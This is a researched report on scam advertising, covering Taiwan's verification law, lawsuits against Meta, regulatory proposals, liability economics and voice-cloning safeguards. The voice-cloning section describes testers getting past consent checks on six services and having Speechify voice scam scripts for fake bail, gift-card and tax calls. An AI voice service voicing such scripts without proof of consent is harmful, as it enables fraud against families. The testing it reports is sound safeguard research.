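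Each ad must be labelled as an ad and name the advertiser and the funder. It must also disclose any deepfake or AI-generated image of a person. Scammers are unlikely to comply, but a missing disclosure gives regulators a simple violation to penalise.

Once a platform knows that an ad is fraudulent or clearly involves fraud, it must remove or block it, suspend the advertiser and give the police the advertiser's details. If the police or a regulator notifies it, it has 24 hours to take the ad down. The text in Taiwan's official gazette, the 總統府公報, sets these fines:

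| Breach | Ordinary fine | Fine in serious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to verify an advertiser or disclose the required details | NT$200,000 to NT$5 million | NT$1 million to NT$25 million |
| Failing to remove a notified ad in time | NT$500,000 to NT$10 million | NT$2.5 million to NT$100 million |

NT$1 million was worth about US$33,000 in May 2025. In serious cases of failure to remove ads, the ministry can also have internet providers slow or block the service.

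A platform that breaks the removal rules is jointly liable, with the advertiser and the funder, to people who lost money because they believed the ad. Suppose the police report the Musk video on Monday, the platform leaves it up, and on Thursday a man sees it and sends the scammer NT$1 million. He can claim the full amount from the platform, which will rarely be able to recover it from the scammer. Unlike under the EU's planned recourse rule, the platform's liability does not depend on a bank having refunded him first. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, says the aim is to "re-internalize liability" for scams that platforms amplify.

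If the man had paid before anyone noticed the scam and the platform then removed the ad on time, the platform would owe him nothing under this rule. It would also owe him nothing if it had failed to verify the scammer but did not know about the fraud, though it could be fined. The outcome is less clear if he paid on Sunday and the platform ignored Monday's notice, because the text does not expressly limit liability to later losses.

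The law also makes it easier for victims to sue. They do not have to pay court fees up front, and those with the same main arguments can choose one or more people to sue on behalf of the group.

### How Taiwan has enforced the law

The Ministry of Digital Affairs imposed the first fine in May 2025, penalising Meta for failing to disclose who was behind two Facebook ads. Taipei Times (2025) reports a fine of NT$500,000 for each ad. An English statement from the ministry gives NT$50,000, but that must be an error because it is below the legal minimum.

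That summer, Meta missed the 24-hour deadline for removing ads that Taipei's city government had reported. Meta said the city sent its notices on paper, so staff had to retype long web addresses by hand and confused characters such as the number 1 and the letter l. The Ministry of Digital Affairs fined Meta NT$2.5 million anyway, bringing the company's total fines to NT$18.5 million, according to the ministry's *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*. The ministry also told Meta to process paper notices faster, and opened an electronic reporting system to local governments that September.

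### How far scam ads fell

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters in 2025 that stricter rules over the previous year had cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and of ads impersonating someone by 94%. But in Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%, according to the documents described in Carrier Management.

Both findings could be accurate. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification, while the ministry measured results over a longer period for two types of scam that it was trying especially hard to stop. The ministry had also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a portal for public reports and formed partnerships to detect scams. Reuters does not say how the ministry calculated its percentages, so 96% is a weak basis for predicting the law's effect elsewhere.

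Official counts can also mislead if a platform knows how regulators search for scams. When Meta feared that Japan would make verification compulsory, its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users entered in its public Ad Library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found. After a few months they were finding almost none, and Japan did not impose the rule. The deletions would make the search results look cleaner than the platforms as a whole, although Stone pointed out that they also removed the ads from Facebook and Instagram. Meta later used the tactic in other countries, though Reuters does not list Taiwan among them.

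The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in September 2026 that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan since March 2024. A large number of removals can result from better detection or from more scams, and it does not measure how many scam ads users still saw.

### Where the blocked ads went

Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. If a campaign has a budget of $10,000 for Taiwan, Japan and Australia, and Meta blocks it in Taiwan, Meta's ad software can spend the whole $10,000 in the other two. Meta found in experiments that this was happening. A document from March 2025 noted that revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move with it.

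This is unusually direct evidence of displacement, because Meta could observe the same advertisers in every country. The British data on international payments show only that one kind of scam grew after the rules changed for another kind. But Reuters does not report what proportion of the blocked ads reappeared, so the worldwide reduction could be anything from small to nearly as large as the fall in Taiwan.

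Rerouting also kept verification cheap for Meta, which recovered much of the lost revenue elsewhere. If Meta verified advertisers everywhere, it could not reroute the ads. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to another 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Some of this revenue would come from scammers, so losing it would hurt Meta but not society.

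### Fines, liability or verification

The threat of fines best explains why Meta complied. Taiwan had already passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify financial advertisers. Taipei Times' *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* describes police rules for enforcing it against fake ads that used famous people's names. Meta asked for and received more time but still did not satisfy the regulators.

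They then demanded that platforms verify every advertiser, and warned Meta of a $180,000 fine for each unverified scam ad, close to the new law's ordinary maximum. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

There is much less evidence that liability to victims mattered. Reuters' account of Meta's calculation mentions only fines. A platform can avoid most of the liability by removing ads promptly once it knows about them, so liability may have sped up removals, but nobody seems to have measured this. In Meta's tests, verification also reduced scam ads in Singapore, which has no equivalent liability.

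Verification probably works partly by making bans last. Without it, a banned advertiser can return the same day with a new email address. According to one of Meta's analyses, unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If scammers were less willing to submit details, this comparison overstates what verification can achieve, because some of them would find a way to pass if it were mandatory.

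Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested how hard it was to advertise a scam. He rented accounts through advertising agencies for $30 or less each and ran ads promising a 10% weekly return. More than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil saw them. He wrote in Taipei Times (2025) that he could not run the ads in Taiwan or Singapore because they require verification. A professional gang might have tried harder, for example by hiring someone with real documents.

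### What would outweigh the revenue

Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of the penalties that would make scam ads unprofitable, assuming that the company earns $7 billion a year from higher-risk scam ads, that all of this is profit, and that it considers only money.

The EU's maximum fine of 6% of worldwide turnover would be $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue. Politis' *EU Demands Meta Dismantle "Addictive" Design on Facebook and Instagram* puts the maximum in 2026 above €11 billion. If a quarter of the $7 billion in annual revenue comes from the EU and a case takes four years, Meta would earn $7 billion from the ads in the EU during the case. The expected fine would exceed that revenue only if Meta thought a $9.9 billion fine was at least 71% likely. A fine below $7 billion could fail to deter Meta even if it were certain.

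Taiwan's threatened fine was much larger relative to the revenue at stake. Before the new rules, about 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. At $180,000 each, fines on 1,900 ads a year, or about five a day, would have equalled that revenue. The fines Meta paid in 2025, about $590,000, equal about 15 hours of it. They could be small because the threat had already made Meta comply.

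Liability differs because it grows with victims' losses. Scammers will not keep buying ads that cost more than they bring in, so victims must lose more than Meta earns from those ads. The table shows when Meta would gain by refusing an ad that earns it $100, assuming that victims lose $5 for every $1 scammers spend on ads, a ratio nobody has measured, and that honest advertisers pay the same prices as scammers.

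| Share of victims' losses Meta pays | Liability if the ad is a scam | Meta gains by refusing the ad if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 | 20% |
| 50% | $250 | 40% |
| 25% | $125 | 80% |
| 20% or less | $100 or less | Never |

The chance of fraud in the last column is $100 divided by the liability. On these assumptions, Meta would have to pay about 21% of all losses for even a 95% threshold to make financial sense. If victims lost $20 for every $1 of advertising, paying about 5% of losses would be enough.

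The important figure is the share of all scam losses that Meta would pay, counting victims who never claim and scams the rule does not cover. Taiwan's rule makes a platform liable for a victim's entire loss, but only if the platform mishandled an ad it knew about, so that share could be very small. Like the EU's recourse rule, Taiwan's rule gives platforms little reason to look for scams nobody has reported.

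Meta estimated that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. If verification reduced that cost by 29%, Meta would save $2.7 billion. That saving is more than the $2 billion cost of checking advertisers worldwide, but much less than the total cost if Meta also lost 4.8% of its revenue. Verifying advertisers only in Europe and Britain would presumably cost less and might be worthwhile, although some of the scam ads would move to other countries.

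### Verification in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would supply 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. According to the documents, the share was 55% in 2024. Meta says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. It told The Record that it was not aiming for 100% because verification works best as one of several measures chosen according to risk.

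Meta's target would extend checks to many countries that do not require them, which should reduce displacement. But the target is a share of revenue rather than of advertisers, and the 10% of revenue it leaves out would have been about $16 billion in 2024. Scammers who spend little on each account could fall within that 10% if Meta misjudges their risk. Google, by comparison, says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

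Verified accounts can also carry scams. In late 2024, Meta found that half the advertising from newly verified Chinese agencies broke its rules. Consultants hired by Meta reported that scammers in China were using AI to forge documents in case Meta checked their identities. A platform therefore has to keep monitoring advertisers after verifying them and hold agencies responsible for the clients they bring in.

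Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it does not show how many it missed. *Grandma got her gun* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2026) described scam ads for fake gun permits that had reached millions of people on Meta's platforms. The ads used AI-generated material and often targeted older people and veterans.

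On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. It said millions of these ads had been shown billions of times in the EU, and singled out AI-generated or manipulated images in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment. The Commission wants Meta to identify who is behind its ads, for example by verifying advertisers, and to exchange warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. The Commission can impose a fine only if it confirms the finding after Meta has replied.

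## Lawsuits and rules on platforms' responsibility for scam ads

Outside Taiwan, people who lose money to scam ads rarely recover it from the platform, because American and European laws protect platforms from liability for much of what others post. In 2026, courts in both places found limits to that protection. But a German ruling against Meta compensates the people scammers impersonated rather than the people who lost their savings, and the American investors who got furthest lost their case three months later.

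### Two legal shields

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a scammer writes a false ad and Facebook shows it, a victim generally can't sue Meta for publishing it, even if she can prove Meta knew it was false. This protection does not cover content the platform helped to create. To decide whether it did, courts since a 2008 case about the housing website Roommates.com have asked whether the platform materially contributed to what made the content illegal.

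The EU's hosting exemption, in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, is weaker. To qualify, a host must remove illegal content it knows about and play a neutral role, and the EU's highest court has been narrowing what counts as neutral. In June 2026, the court held in a case involving Coyote System that a platform controls users' content if its algorithm determines how and in what order people see it. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes the Frankfurt judgment against Meta as one of the first to apply this reasoning to a major social network.

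To win damages from a platform that has lost its legal immunity, the person suing must still show that the platform broke a law, such as a ban on helping fraudsters or on using someone's picture without permission.

### The fake Finanzfluss ads

Finanzfluss is a German financial-education company with 1.65 million YouTube subscribers. From 2024, scammers ran ads on Facebook and Instagram using its name and pictures of its co-founder, Thomas Kehl. The ads led to closed WhatsApp groups that promoted fraudulent investments. In *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher* (Scheibchen, 2026), Kehl said that scammers now use AI-generated videos and faked chats. One victim wrote to Kehl blaming his share tips for a loss of about €50,000, then sent him screenshots of WhatsApp chats with an impostor.

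Finanzfluss reported more than 1,000 fake ads from over 300 accounts, and some stayed up for as long as two months. New ones appeared almost daily, and the company needed a full-time employee to find and report them. Finanzfluss never advertises, so Meta could have assumed that any ad in the company's name was fake.

On 16 September 2026, the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected Meta's defence that it was a neutral host that supplied infrastructure and automated tools while users chose the content and the audience. The court found that Meta decides when and in what order ads appear, and that its algorithms control which posts users see in their feeds. It treated this as control over the content, so Meta could not escape liability by saying it didn't know about the fakes.

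An earlier ruling by a higher court in Frankfurt had required less of Meta. In March 2025, in a case brought by the doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen, the court held that Meta's duty to look for equivalent ads itself begins only when it is told about a deepfake ad, according to ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026). Warsaw's appeal court has also held Meta liable for scam ads, in a case brought by the businessman Rafał Brzoska and Omenaa Mensah (XYZ.pl's *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta’s advertising model*).

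### What the Frankfurt court ordered

The judgment bans Meta from distributing such fakes in future, which goes beyond removing the ones Finanzfluss reported. The ban covers specific examples and close variants, such as an account called "finanzfluss499" (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*). The court rejected broader wording as too vague. Meta can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation.

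Meta must also compensate Kehl and the company behind Finanzfluss for the harm the fakes caused, though the court has not set an amount. Meta must give them a list of the fakes, showing how many views each got and how much revenue Meta earned from it. That list could be unusually precise evidence of what a platform earns from a scam campaign.

The victim who lost €50,000 gets nothing from this judgment. According to *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung* (Schebitz, 2026), the claims relied on rights in a name, a picture and a company's reputation. Those rights belong to the people and firms that scammers impersonate, so a defrauded investor would need a different claim. German law generally does not compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness, so he might have to prove that Meta deliberately helped the scammers or broke a law meant to protect investors.

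The judgment was not final when the court issued it. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. An appeal would go to the higher court that ruled in von Hirschhausen's favour.

If other courts follow the Frankfurt ruling, banks may find it easier to use the EU's planned right of recourse. A bank could argue that running an ad auction is enough for a platform to lose the exemption, so the bank would not have to show that the platform ignored a notice. The platform could reply that the recourse rule refers to the conditions in Article 6(1), which concern only knowledge and removal. Either way, the recourse rule would still not cover most investment scams.

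### Does ranking an ad mean controlling it?

Johnson (2026) criticises the ruling in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Johnson argues that platforms rank content automatically, so they can rank a post without knowing what is in it. On this view, the ruling sets a standard no platform can meet and gives platforms a reason to abandon targeted advertising, which would hurt small businesses. Johnson wants governments to pursue the fraudsters instead.

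The court relied on control rather than knowledge, so the point about automation doesn't fully rebut its reasoning. Meta also knew a lot about this campaign, because Finanzfluss had reported so many of the ads and described in a letter how to recognise the fakes. Meta seems unlikely to give up targeting, because it earns about 98% of its revenue from advertising, and checking advertisers more carefully would probably cost it much less than losing targeting would.

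Pursuing fraudsters is worthwhile but difficult. Kehl believes many of those who copied him operate through shell companies in Asia. In Meta's own tests, verifying advertisers reduced scam ads, which suggests that pressure on platforms can prevent some fraud even when police can't reach the criminals.

Johnson's argument is stronger for ordinary posts than for paid ads. The Frankfurt ruling applies to fake profiles as well as ads, and nearly every large platform ranks its users' posts, so little of the exemption would remain if ranking alone removed it. Paid ads are easier to treat differently, because the platform takes money for each one and can review it before anyone sees it.

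### American claims that try to avoid Section 230

Since *Goddard v. Google* in 2009, American courts have widely held that Section 230 shields platforms from many claims over fraudulent ads. People suing Meta over such ads therefore try to base their claims on something the company itself wrote, promised or did.

| What the claim is about | Effect of Section 230 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading scammers' ads | Blocks the claim | A judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta* in March 2026 |
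| Using AI to write part of the ads | May not block it | *Bouck v. Meta* survived in March 2026 but failed in June on other grounds |
| Breaking promises in Meta's terms | Does not block it, according to a 2024 appeal ruling | The judge in *Bouck* found no binding promise |
| Misleading the public about safety | Still in dispute for scam ads | Consumer Federation of America's suit |

*Suddeth* and *Bouck* both involved ads for Chinese penny stocks, and Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, decided them on the same day. In *Suddeth*, people whose likenesses scammers had used argued that Meta was responsible because its algorithms amplified the ads, which they wanted the court to treat as a way of developing content, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. Seeborg rejected this argument because the scammers alone had chosen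 the false message and Meta's targeting tools were neutral. His view is nearly the opposite of the Frankfurt court's.

The investors in *Bouck* saw ads impersonating people such as Kevin O'Leary, a businessman from the TV show *Shark Tank* (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). The ads led to WhatsApp groups, where scammers coached the investors to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. As the price rose, the scammers allegedly sold their own shares. Investors say they lost more than $300 million, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

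These investors alleged that Meta's software had written part of the fraudulent ads. If an advertiser enters a promise of huge weekly returns into Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, the tool can produce ads with new text and images. Seeborg held that this material would be Meta's own creation, even though the scammers had inspired it. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, points out that the same reasoning could leave much generative AI output without Section 230 protection.

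Meta also argued that software had reviewed the ads, so nobody at the company knew they were fraudulent. Seeborg called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software to review them. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks Seeborg gave too little thought to when a machine can be said to know something. That question will matter more as companies automate more ad reviews.

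The investors' argument that Meta had helped to write the ads had overcome Section 230, but it then led Seeborg to dismiss the case on 11 June. A 1998 federal law bars many class actions that use state law to sue over false statements connected with buying securities. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the ads, the investors were suing over Meta's own false statements about securities. Another judge dismissed two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, for the same reason in July.

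Suits over fake cryptocurrency investments may avoid this obstacle, because the 1998 law mainly concerns securities that trade on national exchanges. In September 2026, three users from Florida, Georgia and Illinois filed a class action against Meta in San Francisco, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). They say that Facebook or Instagram ads led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers told them to send money or cryptocurrency to digital wallets. They accuse Meta of helping to create, place and target the ads. Judges who agree with Seeborg would probably allow the claim about creating the ads despite Section 230, but reject the one about targeting them.

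Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, has the most advanced of these cases. Scammers used his likeness to advertise fake cryptocurrency investments. In June 2024, Judge Casey Pitts let him try to prove that Meta was negligent, according to Stempel's *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest's US lawsuit*. The two sides are now exchanging evidence. Like Kehl, Forrest is suing over the use of his image in ads, so a win would not directly repay anyone who invested. Goldman told American Banker that the rulings for Forrest and the *Bouck* investors are outliers, and that the appeal court above both judges keeps rejecting attempts to avoid Section 230 by pointing to algorithms.

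### Promises, public statements and government suits

The same appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, has been more willing to enforce a platform's promises. It held in 2024 that if Meta promised to "take appropriate action" against scam ads, suing it for breaking that promise does not treat it as a publisher (California Insider's *Court Rules Meta Must Face Lawsuit Over Fraudulent Ads*). But a victim still has to show that the platform made a binding promise, and Seeborg read Meta's terms as imposing duties on users and describing only what Meta hoped to do about fraud. Holding platforms liable for broken promises also gives them a reason to promise less.

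The Consumer Federation of America is suing Meta in Washington, DC over its claims about the safety of its platforms. According to Winters, Meta has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its terms of service prevent the suit and that Section 230 protects it. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* describes how Massachusetts' highest court recently rejected Meta's Section 230 defence against claims that it misled the public about Instagram's safety. That case concerns children's compulsive use of Instagram, but the distinction between what users post and what Meta says about itself could also apply to scams.

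Governments can seek remedies that individual victims can't easily get. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, seeking civil penalties, changes to its advertising practices and the return of money to defrauded consumers. The US Virgin Islands had sued the company over scam ads and child safety in December 2025.

### The FTC's notice and a bill in Congress

On 24 September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies should cover platforms' role in spreading these scams. It asked about the tools that help advertisers find the people most likely to respond. In the notice, the FTC criticises platforms that profit from improving ads whether or not the advertiser is legitimate (MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*, 2026) and argues that technology companies "internalize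 the revenue but externalize the risk" (Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*). *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation* (McDermott, 2026) describes possible requirements for platforms' advertising systems, but the FTC has not drafted any yet.

A rule would let the FTC seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from companies that break it, as well as refunds for consumers. The agency would write the rule under Section 18 of the FTC Act, which authorizes rules against the unfair or deceptive practices that Section 5 bans.

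Platforms could use the FTC's earlier position against it. When the agency proposed the impersonation rule in 2022, it declined to ban "assisting and facilitating" impersonation because neither relevant section of the law expressly authorises such a ban (Rupy, Scott and colleagues, 2022, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule Prohibiting Impersonation Scams*). In 2024 it considered a narrower ban on knowingly supplying the means of impersonation. Section 230 is another obstacle, since its exception for federal criminal law does not cover the FTC's civil cases. A rule about how platforms vet advertisers would probably be easier to defend than one making them liable for what the ads say.

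The FTC accepted comments until 30 November. In *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them*, the consumer group Truth in Advertising argues that the FTC should hold those who enable these scams accountable. The original impersonation rule took more than two years to go from this stage to a final text, so a new rule is unlikely before late 2028.

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the SCAM Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno introduced in 2026. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable steps to verify advertisers, and would let the FTC and state attorneys general enforce that requirement. It would not make platforms refund victims automatically. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

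### Britain's draft code

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest social media and search services to use proportionate systems to protect users from fraudulent paid ads, and to act quickly against any such ads they learn about. What counts as proportionate depends partly on how much control the service has over where ads appear, so a platform that runs its own ad auction should have to do more than one that leaves placement to another firm.

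Ofcom published a draft code on these duties in July 2026, recommending measures to prevent and remove fraudulent ads. A platform that adopts these measures counts as complying, though it can use other methods if they meet the duties. This gives platforms more certainty than Australia's "reasonable steps" standard but, as with Singapore's list of duties, little legal reason to do more than the code recommends. Ofcom must finish the code and the government must present it to Parliament before it takes effect, so platforms are unlikely to face these duties before 2027.

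Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act gives scam victims no right to compensation when a platform breaks its duties. Some British victims are bringing a separate group action against Meta, and their lawyers put the average loss at £63,000.

### Fines or compensation

The different remedies send money to different people.

| Remedy | Who receives the money |
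|---|---|
| Ofcom fine | The government |
| Fine for breaking the Frankfurt ban | The government |
| Damages in the Frankfurt case | Finanzfluss's company and Kehl |
| Damages in the suit by three crypto investors, if they win | The investors and others in the class |
| Santa Clara County's suit, if it wins | Public authorities and possibly victims |

A large fine can deter a platform more than compensation would. Meta's revenue was about $201 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine Ofcom could impose would be roughly $20 billion. Lloyds Banking Group estimates that British consumers lose £66 million ($89 million) a year to scams on Meta's platforms. If Meta saw a 1-in-200 chance each year of the maximum fine, its expected cost would be about $100 million a year, more than refunding all those losses. The Lloyds figure is probably too low because it draws on banks' data, which omit victims who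 never report.

But Ofcom may never impose anything close to the maximum, and it would have to investigate first. The Frankfurt fines could in theory cost Meta €250 million for a thousand new fakes, but a court would probably set much smaller sums, and Kehl would have to keep finding the fakes and going back to court. Compensation doesn't require a regulator to choose an amount, but victims have to claim it and may struggle to prove which ad deceived them.

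### Would platforms block too many ads?

The main economic objection to making platforms pay for losses from scam ads is that they would block too many honest ads. A platform that pays for each scam it misses, but not for the harm it causes by blocking an honest business's ad, has a reason to block any ad it is unsure about.

Suppose 100 ads each have a 30% chance of being a scam. As in the earlier example, each ad earns the platform $100 and each scam costs victims $500. Each honest ad also brings its advertiser $200 in profit. If the platform runs them all, it earns $10,000, the 70 honest advertisers gain $14,000 and victims lose $15,000. Not counting the scammers' gains, the total gains exceed the losses by $9,000. But a platform liable for all the losses would pay $15,000 to earn $10,000, so it would block all 100 ads.

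| What the platform pays for | It blocks an ad if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Never |
| Half of victims' losses | 40% |
| All of victims' losses | 20% |
| All of victims' losses and honest advertisers' lost profits | 43% |

On these assumptions, the best threshold for the platform, honest advertisers and victims together is also about 43%. The objection is therefore right that full liability would make the platform block too much, but paying half of the losses would bring it close to the best threshold. Meta's internal threshold for banning advertisers was 95%, a much larger error toward blocking too little.

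The platform could also check advertisers' identities instead of blocking all 100 ads. If the checks let it tell the 70 honest advertisers from the rest, it would keep $7,000 in revenue and avoid the liability. Full liability gives it a strong reason to pay for such checks. They would be hardest on small or new businesses that can't easily prove who they are, and a platform might not bother to check an advertiser who spends only $20.

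Making platforms compensate honest advertisers for wrongful blocks would in theory discourage such blocks, but banned scammers would also file claims. A quick appeals process would cost less, and most advertisers could probably tolerate a day's delay. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to explain removals and handle complaints. American law gives advertisers less protection because Section 230 also shields platforms from liability for removing content in good faith.

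Wrongly blocking ordinary posts does more damage than wrongly blocking paid ads. A journalist warning about the fake Finanzfluss ads might include a screenshot with Kehl's face, and a filter could easily mistake the warning for the scam. People who miss the warning are harmed too, and that harm would not show up in any advertiser's profits. This is a good reason to start with liability for paid ads and leave platforms liable for ordinary posts only after they have been notified of a scam.

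## Voice-cloning services and their safeguards against fraud

A voice-cloning company is involved in a scam before any platform, phone network or bank, because it helps make the fake audio. In 2025, testers found that most leading services would clone a person's voice without real proof that the person had agreed. One of those services was still generating audio from obvious scam scripts in 2026. Better safeguards exist and some are cheap, but several protect celebrities better than ordinary families. Most of these safeguards stop working when a scammer runs the model on his own computer.

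### From a short recording to a usable voice

Developers train a voice-cloning model on recordings of many people so that it can reproduce differences between voices, such as pitch, tone and cadence. Copying a new voice then usually requires no further training. The software converts a sample of the voice into a list of numbers that describe it, and a speech model uses those numbers to read the user's text aloud in that voice. Speechify, a text-to-speech company, accepts samples of 5 to 60 seconds, according to a complaint by the Consumer Federation of America (2026).

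Speech generated from typed text works for a voicemail or a short outburst, but it is awkward in conversation because the scammer has to type every reply. Voice conversion software avoids this by changing the scammer's voice into someone else's as he speaks. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan cites September 2025 research by the security firm NCC Group, which found that people with limited skills and money could get the tools to convert their voices live.

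A hosted service, which runs the model on its own computers, can check the customer's account, the voice sample and the script, but usually not the call in which the cloned voice is used. Voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, has no script unless the service transcribes the speech. A company that also sells automated phone agents may handle the call itself, and could then check the phone number and both sides of the conversation.

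### Asking the person whose voice it is

The weakest consent check is a box the user ticks to claim permission. A stronger one makes the user read out a new script and compares that voice with the uploaded sample. ElevenLabs, a large voice-cloning provider, describes a check of this kind, called Voice CAPTCHA, in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026). A scammer who has only a video of someone's daughter should fail it, because his voice doesn't match hers. ElevenLabs does not say there which of its cloning products require the check.

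To confirm that a speaker consents to having their voice cloned, a service has to check that the voice matches the sample, the words match the consent script, and a live person is speaking. Skipping one of these checks makes the others much less useful.

Requiring the speaker to read out a script takes most honest users less than a minute, but it can exclude some of the people who need cloning most. A man who has lost his voice to motor neurone disease can't do it and has to rely on old recordings. An audiobook publisher may have a narrator's written consent when she isn't there to read the script. A service could let its staff approve such cases, but that costs money, and scammers could forge the documents.

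### Six products and one employee's voice

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, tried to clone an employee's voice on six services using existing recordings. It published the results in March 2025 in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* It also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions, which some did not answer, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*. The prices below come from NBC Miami.

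| Product | Proof of consent required | How well it worked | Price of a custom clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User's own statement | No real barrier | $5 |
| Speechify | User's own statement | No real barrier | Free |
| PlayHT | User's own statement | No real barrier | Free |
| Lovo | User's own statement | No real barrier | Free |
| Resemble AI | Sample recorded in real time | Testers easily got past it | $1 |
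| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Somewhat effective | Free |

Consumer Reports concluded that four of the six companies had failed to take basic steps. NBC counted five with weak safeguards because it included Resemble AI. The journalist Claburn reports that four of the services, including Descript, asked new users only for a name and email address.

The test used one voice and a small sample of companies, and it does not show how often scammers use these products. But a scammer needs only one service that will accept their recording, so the service with the weakest safeguards matters more than the average one.

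Someone could get past Descript's consent check by using a voice clone from a less careful company to produce the consent statement. Descript's spending on safeguards therefore protects people less when its rivals spend nothing, much as a bank's half of a shared control does little if the platform doesn't install the other half. A rule that applied to all hosted voice-cloning services would make each company's check more useful.

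### Speechify a year later

The closest thing to a retest covers only Speechify. For its July 2026 complaint, the Consumer Federation of America and law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure.

Speechify now asked users to read out a script, but the testers found that it accepted speech that did not match, so the new step added almost no protection beyond the tick box. Users still needed only an email address to open an account. They also had to type in a name when they declared that they had the right to use a voice, but the company did not check the name.

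The testers then entered scripts based on known scams. In one, a supposed tax official threatened criminal charges. In another, a boss asked an employee to buy gift cards, and in a third, a crying grandchild needed $5,000 for bail. Speechify's software read them all without a warning, in what the complaint calls a "breathless, panicked voice". It also recreated the message from a fake Joe Biden phone call that told New Hampshire voters in January 2024 not to vote.

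The federation's complaint to the FTC and state attorneys general argues a case against Speechify, and it does not state how many scripts the testers tried. But a grandchild asking for bail is about the easiest script for a filter to catch, so Speechify's failure to catch it is a bad sign however many others the testers tried.

The price is unlikely to deter scammers either. Speechify advertised its cheapest plan that includes cloning at $19 a month and, according to the complaint, charges for a full year at once, which would be $228. A single $5,000 bail payment would cover that more than 20 times.

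In Senate testimony submitted the same day as the complaint, Winters used the Speechify results to argue that Congress should require proof of consent before companies let users clone real people's voices.

### Blocking famous voices

A service can compare each sample with a list of well-known voices and refuse any that match. ElevenLabs calls its version No Go Voices and says it covers public officials, candidates and celebrities. This should stop someone from using ElevenLabs to clone Elon Musk's voice and promote a trading scheme. It also restricts satirists, and a studio with a celebrity's permission may have to ask for an exception, but most users won't be affected.

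A list of blocked voices has to include the right people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) reports that when researchers tried to make election disinformation with six tools, they got convincing clones of politicians' voices in 80% of tests. According to OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024), ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians but not the continental Europeans, including French president Emmanuel Macron. ElevenLabs says it now expands the list as elections approach.

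No list can include everybody's daughter, though, so this safeguard does little about fake relatives.

### Screening the script

Voice-cloning services can protect private people as well as famous ones by screening the text that users want a cloned voice to say. But holding every script that asks for bail money would delay some honest users unless the service had enough staff to review those scripts quickly.

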